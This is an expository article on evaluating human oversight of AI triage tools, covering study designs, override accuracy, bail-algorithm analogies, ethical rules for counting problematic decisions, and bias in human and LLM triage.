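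Testing of this kind takes more resources than confirming that a hospital has an override button and a training course. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and resource-intensive empirical tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A hospital can save some resources by running seeded cases during refresher training that nurses already attend. It should also audit a sample of accepted outputs from real shifts. If nurses catch 80% of seeded errors but the audit suggests they catch 45% of real ones, the audit better indicates what happens to patients, provided its reference standard is sound.

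## Testing whether the overseer improves results

To learn whether letting nurses override the triage software leaves patients better off, a hospital has to compare what happened to patients with what would have happened under another arrangement, such as always using the software's triage level. Knowing how many of the software's errors nurses catch does not provide that comparison.

### Three comparisons

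Suppose two emergency departments use the same triage software, and a sound reference standard shows how often each arrangement assigns the right level.

| Who decides | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 70% | 85% |
| Software alone | 80% | 80% |
| Nurses who see the software's level and can override it | 76% | 83% |

We test whether oversight helps by comparing nurses who use the software with the software alone. Letting nurses override the software lowers results by four percentage points in North and raises them by three in South. Whether the software helps nurses is a separate question, which we test by comparing nurses who use it with nurses who work without it. The software raises nurses' results by six points in North and lowers them by two in South.

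People easily confuse these questions. A manager in North who sees accuracy rise from 70% to 76% after buying the software may conclude that human oversight works well, even though accuracy would have been 80% if the nurses had accepted every output.

The strictest test is whether nurses and software together outperform the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy, and neither department achieves it. An evaluator should use separate data to decide which of the two is better, because using the same cases favours whichever did well on them by chance and makes the combination look worse than it is.

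"Software alone" also needs a definition, because a person still takes the patient's pulse and types in the complaint. At a triage desk, the term can mean that the software's first output becomes the final triage level.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, which include triage. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

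If that pattern holds in triage, overrides become more likely to reduce accuracy as the software improves. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested older AI, and an average difference in performance is a poor measure of rare, serious errors.

Much of the research on AI triage compares the software with nurses or conventional triage, so it doesn't test oversight. Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. Across four studies of adults in emergency departments, the AI was good at distinguishing patients who became critically ill from those who didn't, with a pooled AUC of 0.874. Ashour cautions that this doesn't establish better outcomes for patients.

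Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a study of 46,912 visits to emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai Health System. Nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted and were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine learning model. Combining the two predictions did not improve on the model alone. This suggests that the nurses' predictions added little to the model's for admissions in general, but nurses who override the model only when something looks badly wrong might still improve results a good deal.

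### What hospital records leave out

Ordinary records are a poor basis for any of these comparisons, partly because prompt treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have justified an override. Suppose nurses raise the priority of 100 people, 30 of whom would have deteriorated if they had waited. If early treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of those 30, the records show only 10 deteriorations, and override precision appears to be 10% instead of 30%. If treatment had prevented all 30, precision would appear to be zero.

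Records also show only what happened under the option someone chose, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a nurse lowers a patient from level 2 to level 4, the hospital finds out what happens when he waits, but if she raises him from level 4 to level 2, it never learns what waiting would have done. The same problem arises in court, where nobody can observe whether someone the judge detained would have committed a crime if released.

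Comparing patients whom nurses raised from level 4 with those they left there does not show whether raising them helped, because the nurses presumably raised the patients who looked sicker. An expert panel can judge who should have waited, but it has to rely on written records. The alternative is to arrange the work so that similar patients receive different decisions, or to find a place where this already happens by chance.

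### Before and after TriageGO

Many hospitals will start with a simpler method, comparing results before and after they introduce the software. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) did this for a tool called TriageGO in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (*NEJM AI*). They studied 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system.

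*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a June 2026 economic follow-up by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, explains how the tool works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the level with a short explanation and can choose another.

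After the departments introduced TriageGO, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who went on to need critical care, up from 78.8%. The share they missed fell by about a fifth. The study found no change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

Nurses rated fewer people urgent, so the improvement for critical care did not come from simply giving more patients urgent ratings. Figures in the follow-up imply that the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. The share at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, which sent more patients to the quick-treatment stream. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

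A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed, or if the researchers adjusted for whatever did. The departments introduced TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, so one event, such as a wave of COVID-19, cannot easily explain the results in all three. But three departments is a small sample, and a launch can bring training and extra attention to triage as well as new software. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may account for some of the change in patient volume and length of stay.

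The manufacturer funded the 2025 study. Two of the people who wrote the follow-up are entitled to royalties from the technology and work for a company in the manufacturer's group. These ties are a good reason to want an independent trial, though they don't make the results wrong.

The comparison is also between nurses with the software and nurses without it, so the improvement doesn't show that overriding helped. The more relevant finding is that nurses who often agreed with TriageGO outperformed the tool alone, while those who agreed less often performed worse than the tool. This doesn't necessarily mean that nurses should agree more.

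We can produce the same pattern with two nurses who never look at the software. Suppose every patient is either urgent or not, and the software classifies 80% of them correctly. One nurse classifies 90% correctly and the other 60%, and their mistakes are independent of the software's.

| | Skilled nurse | Less skilled nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and software both right | 72% | 48% |
| Nurse and software both wrong | 2% | 8% |
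| Agreement | 74% | 56% |
| Nurse's accuracy | 90% | 60% |

As in the study, the nurse who agrees with the software more often is more accurate than it, and the one who agrees less often is less accurate. Agreement here results from skill and doesn't affect it. If the hospital made both nurses accept every output, both would match the software's 80% accuracy, which would be an improvement for the less skilled nurse but a decline for the more skilled one.

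Differences between the nurses' patients might also explain part of the pattern. A nurse who mostly sees straightforward cases will agree with the software more often and make fewer mistakes.

Overseers can also agree with an algorithm more often without improving results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

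### Hiding the advice at random

A hospital can test whether the software helps its nurses by showing them the software's triage level for a random half of patients and hiding it for the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this design also overcomes the problem of selective labels. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and nurses can either treat a patient at once or let the patient wait.

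| | Level hidden | Level shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited and deteriorated | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Waited safely | 660 | 690 | +30 |
| Treated at once | 300 | 280 | −20 |

Nobody knows how many of the patients treated at once could have waited. But because the hospital divided patients at random, both groups should contain about the same number who could safely wait. Thirty more of them did wait when nurses saw the software's level, so about thirty fewer must have received immediate treatment that they did not need. In general:

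change in errors = change in missed emergencies − change in patients who waited safely

The result is −10 − 30 = −40, or 40 fewer errors per 1,000 patients. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many errors either group contained. A hospital that considers missed emergencies worse than other errors can multiply the number of missed emergencies by a weight before doing the calculation.

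Besides randomisation, the design relies on two assumptions. First, the software's triage level must affect patients only through the nurse's decision, which would not be true if a physician saw the level on the chart and hurried. Second, the group a patient is assigned to must not affect other patients. This is hard to guarantee in an emergency department, where a nurse may apply something learned from the software to the next patient, or one patient may take the last free bed. Randomising whole shifts would reduce these effects between patients, but the study would then need many shifts.

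Ben-Michael and colleagues also define error narrowly. They judge a decision only by what would have happened under the lenient option, which in triage is waiting. Treating a patient at once therefore counts as right if he would have deteriorated while waiting, even if he would have deteriorated just as badly with immediate treatment.

The method was applied to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail for release before trial. The judge saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

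Showing the judge the recommendation reduced disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. But the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The researchers present these results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. A machine learning model analyzed calls and estimated, second by second, the chance that somebody was in cardiac arrest. The trial covered 5,242 calls between September 2018 and December 2019 that the model flagged as suspected arrests. The system showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of these calls and hid it in the rest.

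Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% of 336 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. In the group with alerts, the model sent its alert about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its planners expected a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

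The main result also covers only correct alerts, because the researchers excluded false alarms after randomisation. Ignoring false alarms is a large part of overseeing this system, since more than four in five alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had seen and followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A city might accept that if it has spare ambulances, but otherwise it might prefer dispatchers who sometimes ignore the model.

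According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no reasons for its alerts. That may have made them easier to ignore, but the trial did not test a version with reasons.

A hospital that runs such a trial also has to decide what to hide. Kentucky's courts already gave judges predictions of risk when they added recommendations about bail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that judges' decisions changed even though the predictions had not. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge may find it safer to release someone if she can later point to official advice. Hiding only the recommended triage level would therefore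 test something different from hiding both the level and the predicted risk.

### Limits on what nobody can observe

Hiding the software's level in one group lets the hospital compare nurses who see it with nurses who don't. This does not directly compare nurses with software that decides alone, because nurses make the decisions in both groups. But the hospital knows what the software recommended for every patient. Where the nurse agreed, the software alone would have made the same decision, so only the overrides can make a difference.

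Suppose nurses see 1,000 of the software's triage recommendations and override 100. In 60 of those cases, the software recommended immediate treatment and the nurses let the patient wait. In the other 40, they did the reverse.

| Override | Patients | What the hospital knows | Effect on the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 60 | 54 waited safely and 6 deteriorated | 48 fewer |
| Raised | 40 | Nobody can observe who would have deteriorated while waiting | Between 40 more and 40 fewer |
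| Total | 100 | | Between 8 and 88 fewer |

Even if all 40 patients whose priority was raised could have waited, the overrides reduced the number of errors. Limits like these are called bounds, and they can be calculated without guessing the missing outcomes.

The answer is less certain if a missed emergency is five times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The overrides that lowered a patient's priority then reduce harm by 24 units (54 − 6 × 5). If x of the 40 raised patients would have deteriorated while waiting, the overrides that raised priority add 40 − 6x units. Overall, the overrides reduce harm if x is at least 3. A panel that couldn't reliably say which of the 40 patients needed immediate treatment might still be confident that at least three did.

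The bounds are narrower when people agree with the AI more often, because fewer outcomes are missing. Randomisation narrows them further because it makes the groups similar. If every patient whom the software would let wait did wait, about the same number would deteriorate in each group. So if 20 deteriorate while waiting in one group and 26 in another of the same size, that number is at least about 26 in each group.

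Ben-Michael and colleagues used such bounds to estimate how the PSA would have done without the judge. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often and, for new violent crime, made significantly more errors overall. So the judge improved on the PSA, but the PSA did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions. Finding both results required comparing the judge aided by the PSA with the PSA alone and with the judge alone.

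### Letting the AI's level stand at random

A hospital could compare nurses with the software directly by letting a random half of overrides take effect and keeping the software's triage level for the rest. Unlike bounds, this would show what happens to patients when a nurse's override is not applied.

A trial that kept the software's triage level despite the nurse's override would be indefensible for most upward overrides. If a nurse wants to move a grey, sweating woman from level 4 to level 2, nobody should leave her in the waiting room for the sake of a study. The trial is easier to justify for downward overrides. If the nurse wants to move a man from level 2 to level 3 and the software's level stands, he is seen sooner than she thought necessary. Other patients may wait longer as a result, so an ethics committee would still need to approve the trial, and it would have to stop when the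 department was full.

The telephone services where clinicians lower the urgency of most calls would be a good place to run this trial. It would show how many callers come to harm because a clinician downgraded their call, and how many ambulance dispatches the downgrades avoid.

Randomising only overrides also requires far fewer patients than randomising everybody. Suppose nurses override 8% of outputs, and 5% or 10% of those patients deteriorate, depending on whose triage level is used. A trial would need roughly 860 overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a department would see about 11,000 patients in order to reach that number. If the trial randomised all patients instead, the same effect would change the overall rate of deterioration by only 0.4 percentage points. With an overall rate of about 3%, the trial would need more than 50,000 patients.

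Nurses should not know, when they override the AI, whether the override will take effect. But they have to know the trial is running, and some may override less carefully if they expect the hospital to ignore half of their decisions. If nurses behave differently outside the trial, it can't measure what their overrides would achieve there.

### Comparing overseers who get similar cases

Sometimes similar cases have already gone to different overseers by chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants.

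An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

For each judge, the researchers asked how much misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of people, starting with those at lowest risk. Holding the release rate constant separates skill from leniency. A lenient judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will do exactly as well as the algorithm does at her release rate.

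The algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They did this by comparing judges with different release rates. Suppose that among people with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group.

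This assumes that the judges see similar people, that the line continues to 100%, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as that city's law requires. Judges do not have to be equally skilled.

At the release rates the judges chose, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and the journal version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, reports the same split.

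That finding depended heavily on chance assignment. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and assumed the best and worst for every detained person, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for people whose records looked similar. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

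A court can't let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show who the best are. A hospital would have the same problem with individual nurses.

A hospital could use this method if several nurses shared a desk and took patients in order of arrival. It would have to compare nurses on the same shift, since patients at 3 a.m. differ from patients at noon. The assumption about aims would be harder to defend than for bail. A nurse may raise a patient's priority because the patient is in severe pain or could infect others, and a study that measured only deterioration would count these overrides as mistakes.

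### When a different cut-off would do as well

The two bail studies seem to contradict each other. In Wisconsin the judge did better than the algorithm, while in the mid-Atlantic city nine in ten judges did worse. The tools, courts and judges were different, and the Wisconsin results are interim. The studies also gave the algorithm different tasks.

In the Wisconsin cases without advice, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people and the judge required it for 25.2%. The researchers compared the judge with the PSA without adjusting its strict cut-off, and most of the PSA's disadvantage came from unnecessary cash bail. A less strict PSA might have come closer to the judge, although the interim analysis doesn't show how close. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which removed any advantage judges had gained just by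 being more lenient.

Triage nurses can look skilled because the software's cut-off is badly set. Suppose the software rates too many patients urgent, and nurses downgrade a third of them almost at random. This will free many beds and may reduce errors overall, but an engineer could achieve as much or more by changing the cut-off. Before crediting the improvement to the nurses' judgement, a hospital can rerun past cases with a cut-off that rates as many patients urgent as the nurses did, and compare the results with the nurses' decisions. If the nurses still do better, they are noticing something about individual patients that a new cut-off would not capture.

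## Defining and counting ethically problematic triage decisions

Overrides can make triage more accurate on average and still leave some patients unfairly treated. A decision is mistaken if the triage level is wrong by the reference standard, and problematic if it breaks an ethical rule that the hospital has stated.

Suppose a nurse examines a man with stomach pain, finds nothing alarming and puts him at level 4. An expert panel later decides he needed level 3. Her decision was mistaken, but she broke no ethical rule.

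A second nurse sees many patients who could reasonably go to either level 2 or level 3. She gives level 2 to those who speak English and level 3 to those who don't. The panel would accept each decision, so none is mistaken, but she is giving similar patients unequal priority.

A third nurse lowers a man with chest pain from level 2 to level 4 because his record shows that he comes in every month. He is having a heart attack, so her decision is both mistaken and problematic.

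An evaluator who counts ethically problematic triage decisions by counting mistakes will blame nurses for reasonable judgements that turned out badly and miss problematic decisions that were not mistakes.

### Four rules that an evaluator can count

"Treat patients fairly" is too vague a standard for counting problematic decisions, so a hospital has to write rules that two people would apply in much the same way. It should write them before anyone looks at the results.

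| Rule broken | Who judges | Record | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an allocation guideline | Clinicians who know the guideline | Patient's details and the beds free at that moment | Decisions where the guideline gave an answer and the nurse could follow it |
| Unequal priority for like cases | A panel decides which cases are alike, and an analyst compares their levels | Triage notes without group details, then the final levels | Like cases in each group |
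| Avoidable under-triage of people at high risk | A clinical panel | What the nurse knew or could have found out with a routine check | People whom the panel considers at high risk |
| No individual consideration | An auditor who does not manage the staff | Log of who opened each case, when, and what they entered | All cases that an overseer was supposed to consider |

An allocation guideline specifies who should get a scarce bed. When every intensive care bed is occupied, nobody can follow a guideline that sends the next severely ill patient to intensive care. The evaluator should count these forced breaches separately from other breaches, to avoid blaming the nurse for the shortage.

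An evaluator can test software for unequal priority by copying a case, changing one detail that should make no difference, and running both versions. The evaluator can't rerun a nurse's decision about a real patient this way, and so has to compare different patients who needed the same triage level. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in AI triage, cites a matched-case analysis by Schrader and Lewis in which African American patients received less urgent ratings than white patients and waited longer.

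Under-triage and over-triage need separate comparisons, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average triage level. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) reports that, across 74,564 visits to 15 American emergency departments, staff under-triaged 8.5% of the children and over-triaged 57.1%. After adjustment for other differences, Hispanic children had 1.46 times the odds of under-triage that white children had. Black children had 1.28 times the odds of under-triage and 1.17 times the odds of over-triage.

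Group comparisons don't show which individual decisions were problematic. If nurses under-triage 9% of one group and 5% of another, the evaluator can tell that the first group had four extra errors per 100 people, but not which of the errors were the extra ones.

Under-triage is avoidable if the nurse could have seen the warning sign or found it with a routine question or measurement. For example, leaving a woman with an aching jaw at level 4 is an avoidable error if she is grey and sweating, but may not be if she looks well and her vital signs are normal.

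The last rule applies even when the AI's output is right, because the institution has promised that a person will consider each case. The rule is most clearly broken when an output takes effect without anyone opening the case, or when a review is too short for anyone to have read the case. The denominator must therefore include unopened outputs, which the override rate leaves out. If nurses open 600 of 1,000 outputs and the rest take effect unread, at least 40% of patients receive no individual consideration.

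One decision can break several rules, so adding up the four counts would count some patients more than once. The evaluator should report each count separately, along with the number of decisions that broke at least one rule.

### Triage in a simulated pandemic

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) counted guideline breaches in an experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared hospitals would run out of beds for COVID-19 patients.

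Twenty-one volunteers without medical training played a physician in a computer simulation. Patients kept arriving, and the participants had to send each one to intensive care, a hospital ward or treatment at home. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds. A card for each patient showed the severity of symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants also had a simplified version of the official Dutch guideline for such a crisis, and were told to do good for as many people as possible.

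Each participant went through four conditions, with 16 patients in each.

| Condition | What the AI did | Compliance with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Nothing | Lowest |
| Advice | Gave information and recommendations, and the participant decided | Higher than working alone |
| Divided work | Triaged the patients whom the participant assigned to it | Highest |
| Supervised autonomy | Triaged everyone, following instructions set beforehand | Not significantly different from working alone |

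When the work was divided, the AI alerted the participant if a bed shortage forced it to choose less care than it otherwise would have, and the participant could take the patient back. The AI also returned patients whose scores were too close to separate.

One ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience set the standard. He read all 64 patient cards and judged whether each of the three destinations complied with the guideline. By his judgments, 54% of decisions complied. If every patient had at least one compliant destination, random choices would have complied at least a third of the time on average.

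The shortage of beds explains part of the low figure, because the nurse judged each card without knowing how many beds were free. If six of the 16 patients qualified only for intensive care, three of them would have gone without a bed, so even a perfect participant would have scored at most 81%.

The differences between conditions are also uncertain. Everyone worked alone first, so a lack of practice may have lowered the score for working alone. Each condition had its own set of 16 patients. The researchers built the sets to be similar, but if the set for divided work was easier, that alone would have raised compliance.

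### Why compliance is weak evidence of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a "weak measure" of control because a team can follow the guideline by coincidence. If software applies a guideline well, a nurse who accepts every output will have an excellent compliance record, but we can't tell from it whether she would step in when the software went wrong. Inserting test cases in which the software recommends breaching the guideline would test that directly.

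A breach also does not always show a loss of control. Under the guideline, severely ill but relatively fit patients were supposed to go to intensive care. According to the researchers, some participants sent such patients to a ward instead because they expected them to survive there and wanted to keep a bed for someone sicker. The researchers think this strategy improved compliance for the group as a whole, but say their design cannot confirm that participants used it deliberately or that it worked.

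A simple count of guideline breaches may give no credit for saving a bed for a sicker patient. If one intensive care bed is left and two patients who qualify will arrive, one will miss out whatever the participant does, so the count is one breach either way. Yet saving the bed for the sicker patient may save a life. If no sicker patient arrives, the participant has broken the guideline for nothing. Overseers should therefore record a deliberate breach and the reason for it at the time, so that a panel can judge the decision by what the overseer knew about beds and likely arrivals.

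The guideline itself can also be controversial. The official Dutch version prioritized health workers infected on duty over otherwise similar patients. Someone who considers that unfair could accept every number in the study and still object to calling guideline-compliant decisions ethical.

The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions followed participants' personal moral values. They asked participants whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. They then scored each decision by whether it matched those answers. The average scores were close to zero in every condition.

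Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their direct questions did not prompt enough reflection. The score under supervised autonomy is also reason to doubt the measure, because it was still close to zero even though the software took participants' stated values into account by design. The software gave more weight to symptom severity, so the values may have changed few decisions. Either way, the result is poor evidence that people set their values aside during triage.

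Participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between conditions, even though compliance did. With 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but a hospital should not rely on asking nurses whether they feel in control. Feelings of control may also depend on how soon people see the results of their decisions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), experienced ambulance nurses tried a version of the same task and felt less control and less responsibility when consequences emerged much later.

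### When the AI's advice is biased

Overseers are supposed to protect patients from unfair recommendations as well as inaccurate ones. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) tested this in another simulated pandemic, where the AI gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other. The data suggest that participants may not have had enough control to correct the bias. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, so it is a good reason to test for this problem at a triage desk, but not a basis for predicting how much bias nurses will leave uncorrected.

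Such a test needs the condition with unbiased advice, because overseers can introduce bias of their own. Suppose biased advice under-triages one group 12 percentage points more often than another, and the gap in the nurses' final decisions is 9 points. If the gap is 2 points when the same nurses receive unbiased advice, the biased advice added 7 points, or 58% of its own gap. Without the unbiased condition, the nurses would appear to have let through three-quarters of the bias.

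AI models can pick up bias from the words in a patient's record. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three large language models which patient should have priority. With neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who would deteriorate much more often than chance.

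The researchers then added details to the records. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing a patient as a frequent visitor led models away from choosing the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. The results varied a good deal between models. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

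Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, but the phrases did not always state the same facts. One comparison set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These are different clinical situations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording, although recent heroin use is not a good reason to make someone wait longer. Judging the models by whether they moved patients who later deteriorated down the queue avoids much of this problem, because doing so is harmful whatever caused it.

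No nurses oversaw the models in this study. A nurse could catch some of these errors, but she would usually read the same record, and Alexander notes that staff also tend to take patients labelled as frequent visitors less seriously. Human oversight is likely to help least where the overseer shares the AI's bias. A hospital can test for this by giving some nurses a seeded case with the label and others the same case without it. If nurses catch the AI's error less often when the label is present, they are vulnerable to the same bias.

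### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives advice directly to the public, with no nurse to override it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. Three physicians set the right level of urgency.

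ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Errors of this kind count under the third rule because the cases described people who needed emergency care. But all 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

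The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* makes it possible to calculate the rate with other denominators.

| Denominator | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| The same responses, plus four textbook emergencies such as stroke | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |
| All responses in the main test with a single correct level | 43 of 480 | 9.0% |

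The 9% rate includes many people who needed no urgent care, so it is a poor measure of danger. The 17.2% rate counts only emergencies, but it depends on how many textbook cases the researchers chose to add. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the scenarios were not a random sample of what users ask. We also learn much less from running the same asthma scenario 16 times than from running 16 different emergency scenarios once each.

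The required answer format also affects the count. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic versions of the same cases. On the four emergency cases (the two scenarios, each with and without test results), the models under-triaged in 17% of responses when they had to choose a letter in the original format, 50% when they answered a patient-style message freely, and 21% when they answered that message with a letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category.

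Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that an evaluator has to decide how to score conditional advice. "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if you get worse" could be reasonable for one patient and dangerous for another. Their study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it does not overturn the original finding about that product.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage rate was 8% on high-risk questions, compared with 4.7% across all its responses.

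Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by race. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of responses to urgent and emergency cases for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so the test cannot show that the system treated the two groups equally. The prompts also stated a patient's race only when the patient was Black, and the result might have been different if they had described the other patients as white.

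### How overrides can create inequality

Overrides can make outcomes unequal even when the AI errs equally often in every group. Suppose the AI under-triages 10% of people in each of two groups of 1,000. Nurses correct half of these errors in the first group but only a tenth in the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People the AI under-triaged | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the nurses corrected | 50 | 10 |
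| People still under-triaged | 50 (5%) | 90 (9%) |

The overrides reduced under-triage in both groups, from 10% to 7% overall. But people in Group 2 are now almost twice as likely to be under-triaged as people in Group 1. Ending nurses' overrides would make the two rates equal again, but it would also put 60 people back in the wrong queue. Helping nurses catch more errors in Group 2 would be better. Each group's rate matters as well as the gap, because an evaluator who reported only the gap could recommend the wrong remedy.

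Override rates might not reveal the problem. If nurses also made 40 needless overrides in Group 2 and none in Group 1, they would override 5% of outputs in both groups. The evaluator needs a separate detection rate for each group, which requires a reference standard that works equally well for both. For example, triage notes may contain less detail about patients who don't share the nurse's language, and a panel that relies on those notes will miss some of the errors.

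The right remedy depends on the cause of the difference. Nurses may catch fewer errors in Group 2 because they cannot talk to the patients, in which case interpreters would probably help more than training about bias. Nurses may also judge similar patients differently depending on their group. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a finding that Black men in American emergency departments were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged.

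Small samples make these comparisons unreliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 9%, an evaluator needs roughly 640 people in each group. If the rule applies only to people at high risk, a single hospital may need months or years to see that many.

### Child welfare workers and Kentucky judges

Two studies of race and overrides had opposite findings. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the child protection hotline in Allegheny County. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated. The gap was 9% with workers making the decisions.

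Kentucky recommended release without money bail by default for defendants at low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants, so overrides added to racial inequality.

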